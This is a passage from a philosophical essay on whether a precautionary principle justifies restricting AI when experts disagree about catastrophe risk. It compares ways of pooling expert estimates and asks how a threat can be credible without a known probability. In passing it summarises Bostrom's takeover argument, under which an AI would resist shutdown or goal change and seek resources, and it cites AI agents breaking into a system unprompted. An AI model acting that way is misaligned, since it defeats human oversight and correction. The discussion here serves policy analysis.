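Elkin and Wheeler defend this partly by arguing that a response to disagreement should stay within the range of the peers' opinions. If one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and another gives it 90%, they would be foolish to settle on 50%, because both think rain is much more likely than not. The same requirement rules out assigning AI catastrophe a 50% chance merely because experts disagree, since the median estimates in both groups are far below that.

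They also want to preserve agreement about which facts are irrelevant. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of rain in Riga tomorrow and a 20% chance that a biased coin will land heads today, while another thinks the chances are 55% and 60%. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If the forecasters average their probabilities for each combination of outcomes, the pooled probability of rain is 47.5%, but it rises to 51% if the coin lands heads. They would have a reason to pay to see the coin, although neither believes that it is informative. If they instead keep both sets of probabilities, the coin remains irrelevant to rain under each.

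This is a serious objection to averaging, but it doesn't count equally against every kind of pooling. If the forecasters pool the same four combinations geometrically, the probability of rain is about 47% whichever way the coin lands.

Elkin argues in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* that a group should keep the set of its members' probabilities rather than average them, because it should not trade at prices its members would regret. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event occurs, and half the members give the event a probability of 0.12% while half give it 20%. A group that averaged would buy or sell the ticket for about $10, though half its members think it is worth 12 cents and would regret buying, and the other half think it is worth $20 and would regret selling. A group that keeps the set buys only at 12 cents or less and sells only at $20 or more.

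Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, likewise reject the common assumption that the opinion of a group of Bayesians must be a single probability distribution. If they are right, a regulator can represent expert opinion as a range and need not reduce it to a single distribution. Someone who applies Gardiner's principle can then treat the disagreement as a reason to use a rule such as maxmin expected utility, under which the government in the example restricts.

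A drawback of keeping the set is that it ignores how many people hold each opinion. A hundred experts at 0.12% and one at 20% produce the same range as fifty at each figure. Elkin and Wheeler allow that when nine peers out of ten agree, the reasonable response may be for the tenth to join them. But deciding when an outlier has made a mistake requires a judgment that isn't contained in the set.

### Holding one's own view

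Some philosophers think that a person may keep her own estimate when a peer disagrees. One of their arguments is that when two peers judge the same evidence differently, their judgments cancel out, leaving each with the original evidence and whatever it supported. Sometimes keeping one's view is plainly right. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who sincerely denies that 2 + 2 = 4. His denial is good evidence that something is wrong with him, but it gives us very little reason to doubt the sum.

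Elkin and Wheeler reply that someone who always keeps her view treats the disagreement as uninformative. If a forecaster offers to pay up to $20 for a ticket that an equally competent person values at 12 cents, she has some reason to suspect she is overpaying. She may ignore this if she knows something the other person doesn't, but then they are not peers.

Sticking to one's own view also works badly when any one of several parties can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues model a group of well-meaning agents who each estimate the value of a project and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project's true value is −1 and the agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If several AI developers each relied on their own estimate of the danger, the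 most optimistic one would in effect decide for everybody.

This response isn't really an option for a regulator. An individual forecaster may be entitled to her estimate of 0.12%, but a government that hears both groups still has to decide whether to use anyone's number and, if so, whose.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

The methods so far take each forecaster's probability at face value. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suspects that forecasters disagree partly because a single probability combines several things that analysts should ask about separately. Lohn draws on Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence.

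He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief, in the technical sense used here, measures the evidence for a claim. One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the degree of belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, is ignorance. If someone asks for a probability, a natural answer is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

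The degree of support for a claim and the degree of support against it need not add up to 100%. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The accusation supports an 80% belief in his guilt but not a 20% belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness provides no evidence either way.

Lohn records an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. He divides the first number by the sum of the first two to get a probability. Experts with the numbers (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) would therefore both report a 25% chance of catastrophe, although the first claims to know everything relevant and the second has almost no evidence either way and regards catastrophe as 99.7% plausible.

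Conversely, people can have the same degree of belief and report very different probabilities. Lohn constructs an example from two estimates, 0.1% and 25%, which differ by a factor of 250.

| | Certain of catastrophe (belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

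Both groups here have equally weak evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They differ because the skeptics think they have strong evidence that it won't, while the concerned group thinks hardly anyone knows either way. If the real groups were like this, they would be wasting their time arguing further about how AI might kill people, and should instead examine the reasons for expecting safety.

Lohn shows only that this is mathematically possible, and he admits that the groups' actual arguments suggest their degrees of belief do differ. The example also depends on how he turns the three numbers into a probability. If the experts had instead split their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, the same numbers would have given estimates of about 25% and 50%, only a factor of two apart.

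Lohn's 0.1% and 25% are the same two groups' medians at the start of the adversarial collaboration, and 0.12% and 20% are their medians at the end. Lohn also sometimes calls the event extinction, although the forecasters' definition included a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The choice of medians makes little difference to pooling, because the starting medians' average (12.6%) and geometric pool (1.8%) are still on opposite sides of 1.96%.

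Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will occur and, separately, that it won't. The answers would bear directly on Gardiner's condition, since an expert who reports 99% ignorance is admitting that her probability is insecure. But the answers would be hard to check. Lohn concedes that they are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that forecasters have had less practice at giving them.

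### Two rules that treat conflict differently

The same theory has rules for combining two experts' opinions. Suppose neither group admits any ignorance, so that the skeptics are 0.12% certain of catastrophe and 99.88% certain of safety, and the concerned group is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of safety. An analyst multiplies each of the skeptics' numbers by each of the concerned group's:

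- Both point to catastrophe: 0.0012 × 0.2 = 0.00024
- Both point to safety: 0.9988 × 0.8 = 0.79904
- They conflict: 0.0012 × 0.8 + 0.9988 × 0.2 = 0.20072

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales what is left. The belief in catastrophe is then 0.00024 / 0.79928, or about 0.03%. Its plausibility is also 0.03%, since no ignorance remains. Under Ronald Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance. The belief is then about 0.02%, and the plausibility is 0.02% plus 20.07%, or roughly 20%.

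So two analysts who start from the same estimates can reach opposite conclusions about the uncertainty condition. Dempster's rule gives one of them an exact figure far below the break-even probability, so she lets developers proceed. The other uses Yager's rule and gets a wide range that includes the break-even probability, much as if she had kept the whole set. Yager's rule turns the disagreement into uncertainty only because it treats conflict as ignorance, so it can't be used to prove that disagreement amounts to uncertainty.

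The result also depends on how an analyst interprets the experts' estimates and how reliable the analyst thinks they are. A forecaster who reports 20% might mean that the other 80% of her evidence favors safety, or that she is ignorant about the rest. An analyst might also treat each group as only 30% reliable and assign the other 70% to ignorance, as Lohn does in one example. The table shows the combined belief and plausibility in each case.

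| How the analyst interprets 0.12% and 20% | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The remainder is certainty of safety | 0.03% | 0.02% to 20% |
| The remainder is certainty of safety, but each group is 30% reliable | 4.3% to 54% | 4.2% to 55% |
| The remainder is ignorance | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% |

If the analyst allows for a lot of ignorance at the start, the two rules give nearly the same results. Most of the gap between belief and plausibility then comes from that initial ignorance, and very little comes from disagreement between the groups.

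A more basic problem is that both rules are for experts with independent evidence, as Lohn explains, and the skeptics and the concerned group had read the same material and argued with each other for weeks. Two independent sources can together support a stronger conclusion than either does alone, which is why Dempster's rule gives 0.03%, lower than even the skeptics' estimate. When neither expert admits ignorance, the rule amounts to multiplying their odds, a method that *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* recommends as an approximation to Bayesian updating. Under this method, two people who both say 20% get a pooled probability of about 6%. That is sensible if each began at 50% and found separate evidence of safety, but not if they read the same articles.

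For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling. If neither group admits ignorance, the analyst again gets 1.7%, just below the break-even probability.

### Cranks and manufactured doubt

If any disagreement could make a probability unassignable, one stubborn person could make the uncertainty condition hold for anything. Suppose an analyst combines the skeptics' 0.12% with the opinion of a man who is certain that AI will destroy humanity. The average is about 50%. Yager's rule gives a range from 0.12% to 100%. Dempster's rule gives 100%, because it eliminates any possibility that either source rules out, and the man rules out survival. Whichever method analysts use to combine opinions, they still have to judge whose opinions to include.

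Dissent can also serve someone's interests. The rules that protect people from radiation assume that even small doses carry some risk, and *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* argues that any revision should come from rational analysis, not from sowing doubts about the rules' scientific basis. The same standard should apply to people who want more precaution. Under maxmin expected utility, the government in the example considers only the highest probability in the range. An activist could therefore change its policy by getting one alarming estimate accepted, while a company could not change it by sponsoring ten reassuring ones.

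*Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that made this kind of accusation about AI. The editorial dismissed warnings about AI as fearmongering and suggested that they help technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replies that leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley have raised these concerns, and that *Nature* did not have comparable expertise on the other side. This is a good reason not to treat the concerned side as cranks, though it doesn't show that an estimate of 20% is right. The skeptics aren't cranks either, since nine of the 11 were superforecasters.

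Dismissing every minority of experts would also be a mistake. In a 2020 book on Covid-19, the philosophers Nikil Mukerji and Adriano Mannino argued that following a minority of experts can be rational under certain conditions. A German review of the book, titled *Nikil Mukerji, Adriano Mannino*, compares this with Hans Jonas's rule that people should listen more to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of salvation. Jonas's rule was about how to act, whereas Mukerji and Mannino apply the idea to what people should believe. Jonas's version is easier to defend, because a government can prepare for the outcome a minority fears without believing that the minority is right.

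### Selected groups and shared floors

The organizers of the adversarial collaboration recruited people because they disagreed, so the 167-fold gap partly reflects that selection. This weakens the argument's first premise, but experts who weren't selected for disagreement also differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range that includes 1.96%.

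Both sides may also agree on enough to make the decision. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the median skeptic's estimate of 0.12% is right and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 9.6 million. The median members of both groups would favor restricting if the break-even probability were below 0.12%, as it was in the variant of the example with a loss of 50,000. The government could then decide without resolving their disagreement or using maximin.

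A shared floor therefore counts against the uncertainty condition but supports precaution on ordinary grounds. The floor is not very firm, however. The 0.12% is a median, so about half the skeptics gave lower estimates. Some superforecasters in the earlier tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

### When disagreement counts

These objections suggest a series of tests, each stricter than the last. The table applies the tests to three disputes. Two are about AI, and for these it uses the break-even probability of 1.96%. The third is about roulette, between a mathematician and a gambler who believes in lucky streaks.

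| Disagreement counts if | Roulette | Two AI experts who say 3% and 30% | AI groups at 0.12% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It persists after discussion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The parties are also well informed and share their evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Their estimates also favor different decisions | No | No | Yes |
| There is also no good reason to trust one side more | No | No | Disputed |

Persistent disagreement alone is too weak a test, since a gambler who kept disputing the odds at roulette would make them unassignable. Requiring the parties to be informed excludes the gambler, but it still counts a dispute between experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and 30%, even though a government could restrict the AI system on either estimate. As with any range of probabilities, the disagreement should matter only if it affects the decision by more than a trivial amount.

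The condition must require that neither side deserve more trust, because a regulator with a good reason to prefer one group can use that group's estimate. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* discussed whether the concerned group's greater reliance on long theoretical arguments is such a reason. One reader suggested that the group has to rely on them because it predicts a break with the past and so bears the burden of proof. Another replied that this is probably the explanation but doesn't remove the problem, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second reader also took the group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records as a strong sign that its argument is weak. This reader added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because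 they may see their work as among the most important in history.

The superforecasters' track records are less helpful here than they seem, because they come mostly from short-range questions, and no short-range question has tested either group's beliefs about losing control of AI.

The source of the dispute also matters. If the groups gave different numbers because they held different values, a regulator could separate those values from their estimates. But *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, found little disagreement about moral values. It traced the dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect, particularly about how far people can design complex systems and how far the systems' behavior emerges unplanned. Evidence could in principle settle this factual question, and the estimates may become more secure as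 people learn how advanced AI systems behave.

For now, a regulator has no strong reason to adopt either group's number, and two reasonable ways of pooling them lead to opposite decisions in the example. The disagreement is therefore good evidence that the estimates are too insecure to use. The same disagreement between the medians would not affect the decision if the break-even probability were below 0.12% or above 20%.

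## How a threat can be credible without a probability

Gardiner's principle applies only to realistic threats, and "realistic" sounds like it means "not too improbable". But the principle is meant for cases where nobody has secure knowledge of the probabilities. If a regulator can't say how probable an AI catastrophe is, she seems unable to say that it is probable enough to take seriously, because saying so apparently requires knowing something about its probability.

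### Why a bare possibility is not enough

A precautionary principle can't simply drop the credible-threat condition and guard against every possible catastrophe, for reasons the philosopher Neil Manson gave in 2002. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) reports that he found three parts in every precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy. His "catastrophe principle" combines catastrophic damage with the weakest possible level of knowledge, which is that, for all anyone knows, the catastrophe might happen.

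Manson compared this principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelievers might suffer forever. A standard objection is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to protect themselves. The bare possibility of punishment therefore counts against belief as much as against unbelief. Similarly, any precaution might cause a catastrophe of its own.

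Suppose a government bans advanced AI because it might kill everyone. Without advanced AI, scientists might fail to stop a disease that kills everyone. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both options, so maximin gives the government no reason to prefer the ban unless there are grounds for counting the AI disaster and not the disease.

A standard of evidence can also be too strict. Turner and Hartzell point out that if people need strong scientific evidence of a threat before they can invoke the principle, they can't invoke it under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for. They doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it implausible.

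### Standards that do not mention probability

Gardiner asks only that the outcomes be realistic "in some appropriate sense". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, and he judges them by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent and simplicity. He distinguishes plausibility from even a minimal probability, since people can find a threat plausible while thinking it almost impossible. For example, a coin could land heads 40 times in a row without contradicting anything scientists know about coins, although the chance is about one in a trillion.

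AI catastrophe meets Resnik's criteria fairly well. The extinction of large mammals after humans arrived is an analogy, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a small precedent for systems doing harmful things that nobody asked for. But the disease that AI might have stopped also meets the criteria well. Resnik can accept this because he calls only for reasonable measures, which must be proportionate and cost-effective. Someone who combines his standard with maximin has a bigger problem, because maximin gives a nearly impossible disaster the same weight as a likely one.

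Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, has a stricter standard. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), he argues that people must act against a possible massive loss, whatever its exact probability, if prevention isn't excessively costly and the loss meets what he calls "threshold likelihood". To meet this requirement, scientists must understand the mechanism that would cause the loss, and the conditions that the mechanism needs must be accumulating. In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, Shue excludes the possibility that all the oxygen on Earth will burst into flame, because nobody knows of a mechanism for it. Climate change meets the requirement because scientists know how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure their buildup.

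Shue also argues that an unknown probability need not be small, because being tiny is only one possible reason we don't know it. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses AI catastrophe merely because nobody can calculate its probability, but it gives no reason to think the probability is large.

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet shows that Shue's requirement can be too strict. He first thought that the conditions for the most extreme climate changes, such as the collapse of this ice sheet, were not yet accumulating. In 2014, researchers reported that the collapse was already irreversible, though it would probably take 200 to 300 years. Shue concluded that the last chance to prevent a disaster can pass unnoticed long before the disaster begins. That is a reason to act as soon as a threat meets his requirement, and also to worry about threats that don't meet it yet.

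The credibility of an AI threat depends on the kind of catastrophe. If someone used AI to help design a virus, the mechanism would be familiar, because biologists understand how diseases spread and kill. The conditions for such a catastrophe are arguably accumulating too, as AI systems become more useful in laboratory work. An AI takeover is harder to assess. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a mechanism proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a superintelligent system with almost any goal would have reasons to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, to improve its own abilities and to acquire resources.

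This mechanism is much less well understood than global warming. The physicist John Tyndall reported in 1861 that carbon dioxide absorbs surprising amounts of radiation, and nobody has made a comparable measurement for AI takeover. Bostrom's argument gives a reason why a system might resist control, but it doesn't establish whether the systems people build will have goals that lead them to resist, or whether they could defeat everyone who tries to stop them. It is therefore doubtful that AI takeover meets this half of Shue's requirement. It does meet the other half, which is easier to satisfy, because developers keep building more capable systems and letting them act on their own.

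*Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) explains how Daniel Steel, another defender of precaution, chooses the standard of evidence. He lets it vary from case to case but requires consistency, meaning that a precaution should not be worse than the threat it addresses. He also holds that uncertainty must not lead to inaction when a threat is serious.

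A possible answer to Manson is to require consistency. Someone who wants to ban AI because of a speculative takeover then has to consider equally speculative disasters that the ban might cause. She can avoid this only by raising the standard of evidence to a level that the takeover meets and the other disasters don't. There may be no such standard. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably make extinction more likely, and they would say their reasons are at least as good as hers.

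### A lower limit without an upper one

Hopster doesn't think credibility can be completely separated from probability. He argues that if people have any evidence that something might happen, they can express it as a probability, even if it is rough and poorly supported. He therefore takes Gardiner's condition to mean that the probabilities are unclear, not absent. This reading removes the contradiction, but someone who insists on strict Knightian uncertainty can't accept it.

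On Hopster's account, a threat must meet a minimum standard of evidence before its size matters. Above that minimum, the larger the harm, the less evidence people need to justify acting against it. He gives the example of conspiracy theories about 5G mobile networks, which describe enormous damage to health but have no credible scientific basis. The size of the supposed damage is therefore irrelevant.

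The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson asked how anyone applying such a standard should combine a probability with doubts about it. Suppose an expert presents an argument that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is sound. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.5%. Carter and Peterson objected that this method makes precaution harder to justify as doubt grows, when doubt should make people more careful because the estimate might be too low. Hopster replied that their objection lets the outcome vary. Doubts about a forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most 1 meter this century are a reason to prepare for a larger rise. But weaker evidence for a particular worst case does make that case less credible.

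Hopster is right about that, but multiplication doesn't give the regulator an overall probability, because a catastrophe could still happen if the expert's argument is unsound. If she puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 1%, the total is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%. If she can't estimate that chance at all, the total could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%. She can therefore know that the probability is at least 0.5% without having a useful upper limit.

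A threat can be credible without an assigned probability because credibility requires only that the probability's lower limit be above some minimum. The uncertainty condition requires that the regulator be unable to tell whether the true probability is above or below the break-even probability. The table uses an assumed minimum of 0.01% and the earlier break-even probability of 1.96%.

| What the regulator knows about the probability | Is the threat credible? | Does the uncertainty condition hold? |
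|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5%, with no useful upper limit | Yes | Yes |
| At least 5%, with no useful upper limit | Yes | No, restricting is better throughout |
| Between 0.5% and 1% | Yes | No, proceeding is better throughout |
| No useful limit in either direction | Not shown | Yes |

Gardiner's principle could apply only in the first case.

Peterson and the philosopher Dominic Roser have complained that precautionary rules of this kind depend too heavily on where people set the minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.01%, a government would do whatever it takes to avoid a catastrophe whose probability has a lower limit of 0.011%, and ignore one with a lower limit of 0.009%. Hopster answers that the boundary may be vague but there are clear examples on either side of it. That is a fair defense of the principle in general, but it doesn't help much with AI takeover, because people disagree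 about which side it belongs on.

### Experts' alarm as evidence

Druzin and colleagues base the credibility of the threat on what experts think. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They say the "level of alarm" among so many leading AI experts is enough to establish a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", the wording of the Rio Declaration. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This survey answer is the right kind of evidence for a credible threat without a probability, because it concerns what could happen rather than how probable it is.

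Courts and tribunals have accepted similar standards. In an opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In a dispute over asbestos, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The legal scholar John McGinnis says there is no consensus that AI threatens humanity's existence, but under the WTO standard that isn't a decisive objection.

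The asbestos ruling allows governments to act on a minority's warning but doesn't require them to, so it gives only limited support for an obligation to act. Druzin and colleagues also say it is generally agreed that the risk of extinction is "non-zero", which is no stronger than the bare possibility that Manson criticized. Experts' alarm is only as good as the reasons for it. If a thousand researchers are worried because they read the same book, a regulator still has only one argument to assess.

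In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms work this way. To avoid sending anyone home with a heart attack, they treat many people who turn out to be healthy. Price concludes that people who set aside worries about extinction have a much heavier burden of proof than people who take them seriously.

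He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The skeptics' median estimate in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12%, is 12,000 times higher.

The two figures are hard to compare directly because the aviation figure is for a single flight and the skeptics' figure covers the rest of the century. If developers released 10,000 AI systems by 2100 and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.1%, close to the skeptics' estimate. Price could answer that a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, so the limit for extinction should be far lower than the limit for flights.

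A low bar invites the objection called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the wallet. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, people could block almost any activity by describing a terrible enough result. Price calls this a reasonable point, but answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

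His appeal to expertise is the more important part of this answer, since a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a low one. The other part depends on experts' numbers. Price accepts this and says that when a choice is unavoidable, we have to work with imprecise and contested estimates. He can consistently say so because his argument doesn't require probabilities to be missing. But someone who wants to use maximin can't simply borrow his argument, because a regulator willing to work with rough estimates could also use them to calculate expected values.

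### Using the same estimates twice

Anyone who applies Gardiner's principle to AI therefore faces a serious charge, that she seems to trust experts' estimates only as far as justifying precaution requires. She cites the estimates to show that the threat is credible, then calls them too insecure to weigh against the benefits of AI. If a median of 5% is reliable enough to show that the threat is credible, it should also be reliable enough to weigh against those benefits. If it is too unreliable to weigh, it can't show that the threat is credible either.

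The charge is hardest to answer for small probabilities. Showing that a threat is credible means distinguishing a small probability from a negligible one, and people's estimates are worst in that range. As noted earlier, the public's estimates of extinction risk changed about a millionfold with the wording of the question, and nobody has tested whether experts can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from 1 in a million. If they can't, an expert estimate of 0.1% doesn't show that the probability is above a minimum of 0.01%.

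The best reply is that an estimate can be accurate enough to show that a threat is credible without being accurate enough to settle the decision. A bathroom scale that may be wrong by 10 kilograms can show that a suitcase isn't empty, but not whether it is under an airline's 23-kilogram limit. If the minimum for a credible threat is 0.01%, the LEAP experts' median of 5% shows that AI catastrophe is credible unless it is more than 500 times too high. But the same 5% is too insecure to settle the decision if it might be more than about 2.6 times too high, because the true probability could then be below 1.96%. So if the 5% might be 10 or 100 times too high, it still shows a credible threat but can't settle the decision. The skeptics' 0.12% has a smaller margin for showing a credible threat, since it must be less than 12 times too high. It leaves the decision open only if it might be more than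 about 16 times too low.

The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how rough estimates can be useful. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The engineers could have been wrong by a factor of ten and still have been right that the danger was far greater than the managers' target. But they knew the shuttle's hardware, and no one has comparable knowledge of AI systems that don't exist yet.

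So the reply works only if we have some reason, apart from the experts' own estimates, to believe that they aren't wrong by a factor of 500. The skeptics provide a little support, since they had no obvious motive to exaggerate and their median was still above 0.01%. But some forecasters gave much lower estimates, including zero.

Informed people's inability to rule out a catastrophe is better evidence that the threat is credible. Scientists can explain why the oxygen in the air won't burst into flame, but nobody has given a similarly convincing explanation of why people couldn't lose control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. METR thought Anthropic's July 2026 models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, and that reason won't apply to systems that capable. A regulator who accepts none of the experts' probability estimates can still accept that they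 have found no decisive reason to think such systems would be safe.

This makes the case that AI is a credible threat weaker than the case that climate change is one, where scientists understand the mechanism, but much stronger than the case that 5G is one. It also means the regulator must judge the dangers of restricting AI in the same way. If there are equally good reasons to fear that restrictions would leave AI to careless developers and so lead to extinction, maximin doesn't favor restriction.
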